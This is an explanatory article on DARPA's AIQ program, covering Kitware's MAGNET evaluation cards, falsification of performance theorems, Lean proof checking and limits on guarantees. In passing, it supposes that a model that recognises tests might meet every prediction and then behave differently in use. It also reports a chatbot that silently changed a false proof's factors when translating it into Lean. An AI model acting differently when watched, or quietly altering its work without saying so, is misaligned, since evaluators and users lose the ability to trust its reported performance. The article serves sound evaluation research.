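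The right assumption about the model can make the same problem easy. If the evaluator knows that the model computes a parity function, which outputs whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, a wrong model fails on exactly half of all inputs. Twenty random tests would all miss the error only about once in a million tries. Nobody has proved anything comparable for a language model, whose errors may be as rare and concentrated as the hidden run.

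## How the theories are tested and what a passed test shows

Before anyone can rely on a proved limit, someone has to check whether real models meet its assumptions. Kitware is responsible for this in AIQ and is building MAGNET to do it on a large scale.

### From a claim to an experiment

According to the abstract of *MAGNET*, a theorist records a claim in an evaluation card, and the toolkit runs a repeatable experiment that verifies or falsifies it. Kitware says the card documents the claims, the constraints on them and other essential details, like a "contract" between developers and evaluators. If both sides agree on the card before the experiment, a theorist can't add a condition afterward to explain away a failed claim.

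Kitware's announcements don't include a completed card, so the one below is invented. It uses the AIQ-funded theorem by Helm, Johnson and Priebe, which gives a new model the score of its nearest neighbor on a map of models' answers.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The prediction is off by at most γ(δ + 2c), where δ is the measured distance to the neighbor |
| Assumption about scores | Two models' scores differ by at most γ = 0.05 per unit of distance |
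| Assumption about positions | Every measured position is within c = 0.2 of the true one |
| Models | 95 reference models and 20 new ones |
| Data | A benchmark of 1,000 medical questions, some of which serve to make the map |
| Falsified if | Any new model's error exceeds the limit |

Kitware would ask a new model the map questions, find its nearest neighbor and take the neighbor's score as the prediction. It would then ask the new model all 1,000 questions to get its actual score. Suppose the neighbor is 0.05 units away and scored 70 percent. The claim then allows the actual score to differ from the prediction by at most 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 points. A score of 67 percent would support the claim, and a score of 61 percent would falsify it.

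If the proof and the software are both correct, a score of 61 would mean that at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false, but the theorem itself would still hold. If the positions were accurate, γ must be at least 0.1, because the two models were at most 0.9 units apart and their scores differed by nine points. The theorists could then double γ and accept a looser limit, or look for a kind of map on which scores change more slowly.

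If all 20 new models stayed within the limit, the claim would pass. But even if those 20 were a random sample of the models people use, up to about 14 percent of the models in use could break the limit (at 95 percent confidence). Twenty versions of Llama would be even weaker evidence, because they wouldn't be a random sample of those models.

Many guarantees hold only with a stated probability, which makes them harder to falsify. If a claim holds for 95 percent of models, a test of 20 models will produce one failure on average, and four or more less than 2 percent of the time. An evaluator might therefore reject the claim if four or more fail. But a claim that held for only 85 percent of models would still pass that test about 65 percent of the time.

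A claim can also pass because its limit is too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.5, the limit in the example would be 45 points, and almost any model would stay within it. DARPA's 5 percent target prevents this for specific problems. For classes of problems, where the solicitation's prose has no numerical target, the evaluators need to report both whether a limit held and how tight it was.

### Kitware's plan and the released software

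When Kitware presented the MAGNET paper at a San Diego workshop in December 2025, it called the toolkit a prototype and described most of its functions in the future tense. The company planned to generate new text and image benchmarks, run models on its own computers and in the cloud, and create difficult questions unlike those a model usually handles.

Some code was already public. DepScope's *aiq-magnet*, a listing of the software package, showed a single version in May 2026, numbered 0.0.1 and last updated on October 28, 2025. That release predates the workshop, so it does not show whether the work has progressed since. Kitware may well have continued the work in its code repository without releasing another package.

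In July 2026, Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance*, a page about its testing business, said that the company was still developing the MAGNET toolkit. By August, Kitware was calling MAGNET "our open source system for evaluating guarantees on frontier model capabilities". The toolkit could be in use while still in development, but neither description names a theory that Kitware has tested with it.

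The package relies on HELM, evaluation software from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* describes the software as offering benchmarks in a standard format and a single interface to models from many companies. Kitware therefore doesn't have to write separate code to connect to each model and dataset. But HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, which usually means that developers fix bugs but stop adding features, so Kitware may have to add newer models and benchmarks itself.

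Helm, Johnson and Priebe tested their method on HELM-Lite results, which come from the HELM software. If Kitware tested the method on those results again, it would mostly be checking the original calculations. An independent test needs models or questions that the theorists did not have when they developed the method.

### New and difficult questions

Software can write such questions. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, split a document such as a textbook into sections. A language model picks topics from each section and writes a hard question on each topic, with the answer and an explanation. Other models then have to answer the questions without seeing the document. An army could use a fuel manual it issued last week, which would be too new to be in any model's training data.

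Majurski and Matuszek, whose work has no known link to AIQ, compared their generated questions with human-written ones from a dozen existing datasets. Models ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of test, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between their accuracy scores was lower, at 0.74. Generated questions may therefore be good enough to test which of two models is better, but less suitable for testing a 5 percent prediction about a human-written exam. Even a perfect correlation would not show that they are suitable for this, because every model could still score ten points higher on the generated test than on the human-written one.

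Kitware also wants "out-of-domain" questions, which fall outside what a claim covers. Suppose a card covers supply requests in English and the evaluators add some in Polish. If the model fails on the Polish requests, that doesn't disprove the claim. A user would still want to know about the failures, because they show the limits of the claim's scope.

The way evaluators choose questions has a similar effect. Suppose a model answers 99 percent of rewordings correctly. If a program writes 10,000 rewordings and keeps only the 100 that the model got wrong, the model scores zero on that test. This score doesn't contradict a claim about average performance on randomly drawn rewordings, but it is a serious problem for a claim about every rewording. The card has to specify which kind of claim the theorist is making.

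### NIST's part

DARPA announced in 2024 that it would work closely with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) so that people could have confidence in predictions of AI performance. In June 2026, the program page still had the same sentence, in the future tense, with no explanation of what NIST does. NIST staff may belong to the government team that designs the tests with Kitware, but no public evidence confirms this.

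NIST runs its own testing program, described in its *AITE Overview*. Organizations submit models, and NIST tests them on data it keeps secret so that nobody can train on it. Data owners can also submit private datasets. A notice from the American National Standards Institute, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), reported the launch in July. The first three tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

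NIST's overview doesn't mention DARPA or AIQ, so the service isn't evidence that NIST has a role in the program. The service does offer questions that no team has seen, which AIQ's final tests will need.

### The workshop in Seoul

The July 2026 ICML workshop is the most visible sign of contact between AIQ's theorists and evaluators. Its four keynote speakers were Shafto, the statistician Tamara Broderick of MIT, Mengdi Wang of Princeton University and Cozmin Ududec, who leads research on the science of evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute.

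The workshop at which Shafto spoke invited papers on some topics that closely matched AIQ's problems. One was benchmarks with built-in "hardness parameters", which let an evaluator make a task harder by a known amount. For example, the evaluator could raise the number of calculation steps in a fuel problem from two to ten and check whether errors increase as a theory predicts. This is a more demanding test than one average score, because a wrong theory could match the average by luck but would rarely match the error rate at each number of steps.

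Acceptance at the workshop doesn't show that a theory is right. Reviewers had 12 days, papers could be as short as two pages, and the organizers welcomed work in progress. Four of the six organizers of the event where Shafto spoke also had papers accepted, which is common at workshops.

### What Lean checks

According to Kitware, Shafto also described in his keynote recent work that uses AI to translate theories into Lean, a formal language for writing theorems and their proofs. A small program checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so it rejects proofs with gaps that a human reader could miss in a long argument.

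Checking the proof in Lean would confirm, for instance, that if scores change by at most γ per unit of distance and positions are accurate to within c, the prediction error is at most γ(δ + 2c). It can't confirm that γ is 0.05 for real language models. Evidence for that can come only from MAGNET's experiments or some analysis of the models themselves.

A theorem can also pass Lean's check while assuming most of what readers think it proves. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI agents, has machine-checked results with no added axioms and no "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing proof in Lean. But its theorem on generalization takes an earlier statistical bound as a hypothesis, so Lean has checked only that the result follows if that bound is true. The paper states this in an appendix, and an evaluation card for such a theorem should state it too.

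Unspecified constants cause a similar problem. Acharyya and colleagues proved a limit for positions on the map of models, but their theorem doesn't give the value of a constant in that limit. Lean would accept a statement that some suitable constant exists, but the evaluators would still have no number to compare with an experiment.

The translation into Lean can also go wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors without mentioning the change and produced a valid proof. Anyone who took the passed Lean check as evidence that the written proof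 was correct would have been misled.

The main example from Bastounis and colleagues is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper controls the output of an operation using four extra derivatives of the input. The matching Lean result is weaker because it needs five. Lean still establishes the final theorem, but it has not checked all of the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

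For AIQ, what a theorem states matters more than how it was proved. If a team's paper claims an error of at most 4.5 points and the Lean version proves only nine, the evaluators can put nine on the card, provided they notice the difference. Bastounis and colleagues report that translating written mathematics faithfully requires resolving its ambiguities, a problem that is in general even harder than deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. Evaluators therefore can't count on software to translate every theorem faithfully, and somebody has to read the formal statement, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. In *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), for example, AI agents wrote and proved nine quantum algorithms, and human reviewers could concentrate on the problem statement and the model of what a quantum computer is allowed to do.

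It is unclear how much of AIQ's mathematics is ready for Lean, because a formal theorem can use only definitions and results that have already been formalized. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) recommends Lean proofs for suitable theories of machine learning, particularly self-contained results about toy models. Its researchers formalized two of their theorems, which they chose partly because Lean's standard library already had what the proofs needed. *AI4SLT* (2026) is adding tools for statistical learning theory, which it described in February as extremely undeveloped in Lean. Min and seven coauthors (2026) argue that researchers should formalize whole theories, with their definitions and connections, because a single theorem often can't be stated without them. None of these projects has a known link to AIQ.

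The Harvard group's formulas present a different obstacle, because some steps in their derivation are heuristic. Lean would reject those steps however well the formulas match simulations. Someone would have to find a complete proof before Lean could verify the formulas.

### No public results yet

No results from AIQ's Phase 1 evaluation have been found, nor any announcement that Phase 2 has begun. DARPA's program page had no results in June 2026, and Kitware's August account describes the testing without reporting an outcome. Both predate the planned end of Phase 1, probably in November, so the lack of results isn't a sign of failure. The teams' papers include experiments, but in these the teams test their own theories, and the program's evaluators are supposed to check those theories.

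### The same question, asked again

When results appear, their meaning will depend on what the teams predicted. A score from one attempt at each question is the easiest to measure, but it can be a poor guide to how reliably a model does a task.

Suppose a model answers 97 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly on one try. The evaluators then ask each question five times in slightly different words and count it as passed only if all five answers are correct.

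Suppose a model answers 97 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and a stricter test requires it to answer five wordings of each question correctly. If the model always fails the same questions, it also scores 97 percent on the stricter test. If its errors are independent, it scores about 86 percent (0.97⁵). A theory that predicted 97 percent would pass a test of the single-try score in both cases, but its prediction could be 11 points too high for a supply officer who needs the right answer however a clerk words the request.

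A good prediction of the single-try score therefore doesn't settle DARPA's concern about rewording. AIQ's evaluators could address that concern by also asking teams to predict the consistent score.

### Someone looking for failures

A military system also has to deal with people who want it to fail. Suppose a theory guarantees that a model handles 99.99 percent of randomly chosen requests safely, and a test confirms it. An enemy doesn't choose requests at random, but even 23,000 random prompts would give them about a 90 percent chance of finding one that causes a failure, which they could then reuse. A search guided by the model's earlier answers would probably be much faster.

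The guarantee would remain true throughout, because it concerns requests that nobody has selected to cause harm. Only a worst-case bound protects against an attacker, and only for inputs in the set it covers. For example, a proof that covers rewordings of up to 50 words doesn't protect against a 51-word rewording.

Kitware's planned adversarial questions will help expose weak claims of this type, but they can't prove that a claim is strong. Even if the evaluators' search program runs for a week without finding a failure, a different program may find one.

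### Assumptions no test can confirm

Evaluators can check some assumptions directly, for example by counting the reference models a theorist used or measuring whether two groups of questions overlap. Other assumptions, such as the limit γ on how fast scores change, apply to every possible pair of models, so a test can refute them but not prove them.

An assumption about the future is even harder to test. A team may assume that next year's requests will resemble this year's, but a new war or a new form could change them suddenly. The user can watch for changes, but only in features that somebody thought to count. For example, if a card lists the share of requests with the day before the month as 5 percent, a unit can count its own requests every week and stop relying on the guarantee when the share reaches 40 percent.

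The model may also change. A company that sells access over the internet can replace the parameters without changing the product's name, and a guarantee for the old parameters may not hold for the new ones. Testing also assumes that a model behaves the same way during a test as it does in use. A model that could distinguish tests from ordinary use might meet every prediction in testing and then behave differently in use. More tests of the same recognizable kind would not reveal this.

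Unlike testing, proof can remove some of these assumptions. For example, a theorist who derives γ from a model's parameters no longer needs to assume it, though the resulting limit is usually very loose.

### From Phi-2 to current systems

DARPA's 2024 list of test models is now very old. Phi-2, one of the models on it, has 2.7 billion parameters and can take in about 2,000 tokens at a time, or roughly three pages of text. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare a lemma on page 95 of OpenAI's proof with the Lean code. In three minutes and 24 seconds, it found the missing derivative and identified the lines responsible. The relevant material would not have fit in Phi-2's input.

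Current AI systems differ in more than size from the models that AIQ's theories mostly concern, which receive a prompt and return an answer. A current system may search files, run programs and check its work before it answers, so its performance also depends on its tools and on when it stops. If each of 100 steps independently had a 99 percent chance of success and no error could be repaired, the whole task would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. A system that notices and fixes its mistakes could do far better, but a theory of single answers doesn't cover how often that happens.

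Some methods should be easier to transfer than others. The map of models uses only the models' answers, so researchers can place a new proprietary system on it without knowing how it works. But the nearest-neighbor version can't predict a score higher than that of the best reference model. Theories that use parameters or training data apply in principle to any transformer, but outsiders can't calculate their limits for a system whose developer keeps that information secret.

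Kitware seems to have recognized the problem. In December 2025 it promised tests on "current, full-scale AI models", which goes well beyond the solicitation's list, though it hasn't named the models. A pass on Llama would show that a theory's assumptions held well enough for Llama. That would be a reason to try the theory on a newer system, but the evaluators would have to check the assumptions again. The theory would still save work if that check took a few hundred questions and a test without the theory took many thousands.

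### Limits on any guarantee

Some researchers doubt that guarantees for the most advanced systems are possible yet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that followed an international conference, presents numerical limits on risk, like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, as a goal. But it concludes that current models and methods do not allow "strong assurance about frontier system behaviours".

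The agenda itself acknowledges that continued work may change this, and AIQ is work of that kind. AIQ's goal is also more modest. A prediction that a score will fall between 65 and 75 percent is a much weaker claim than an assurance that a system will behave safely, so it could be achievable even if the assurance is not.

Another reply is to prove properties of the software around the model. The agenda includes this approach for code written by AI and for measures to contain AI. For example, a programmer could write a short filter that blocks any fuel order larger than the unit's tanks and prove that it always works. The proof would hold for every model and every attack on the model, because the filter ignores how the order came about. But the filter would pass an order for 400 gallons of water when the unit needed diesel. Such guarantees are strong where people can specify exactly what must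 never happen, but much of what users want from a language model is hard to specify.

A more basic objection comes from a mathematical result in *On the Consistent Reasoning Paradox of Intelligence and Optimal Trust in AI* (2024), by Bastounis, Hansen and three other researchers. They proved that for certain problems, some of them in basic arithmetic, an AI that always answers and treats equivalent wordings alike must give infinitely many wrong answers. Paradoxically, an AI that accepts only one wording of each problem can get the same problems right.

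The task of deciding whether a number is zero shows how wording can make this difference. If the number always arrives as a fraction, such as 0/7, the machine only has to check the numerator. If it may also arrive as a program that prints the number's digits one by one, the machine could read a million zeros and still be unable to rule out a later 1. Examining the program's code doesn't solve the problem in general, for the same reason that no method can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, so a machine that must always answer will sometimes be wrong.

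This rules out a perfect guarantee for all wordings of such problems, but it still allows the guarantees AIQ is most likely to produce. Infinitely many errors can still be very rare, perhaps one in a billion requests. A real system also limits the length of its prompts, so there are only finitely many possible prompts, and the theorem doesn't prevent a model from being right on all of them. It also doesn't prevent a team from predicting an average score to within five points.

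The theorem also applies only to an AI that always answers. Bastounis, Hansen and their coauthors conclude that a trustworthy AI must be able to say "I don't know". Suppose a model gets 970 of 1,000 supply requests right. If it declined 100 requests, including 27 of the 30 it would have got wrong, it would make three mistakes in 900 answers. The supply officer would have to handle the other 100 by hand, including 73 the model would have got right.
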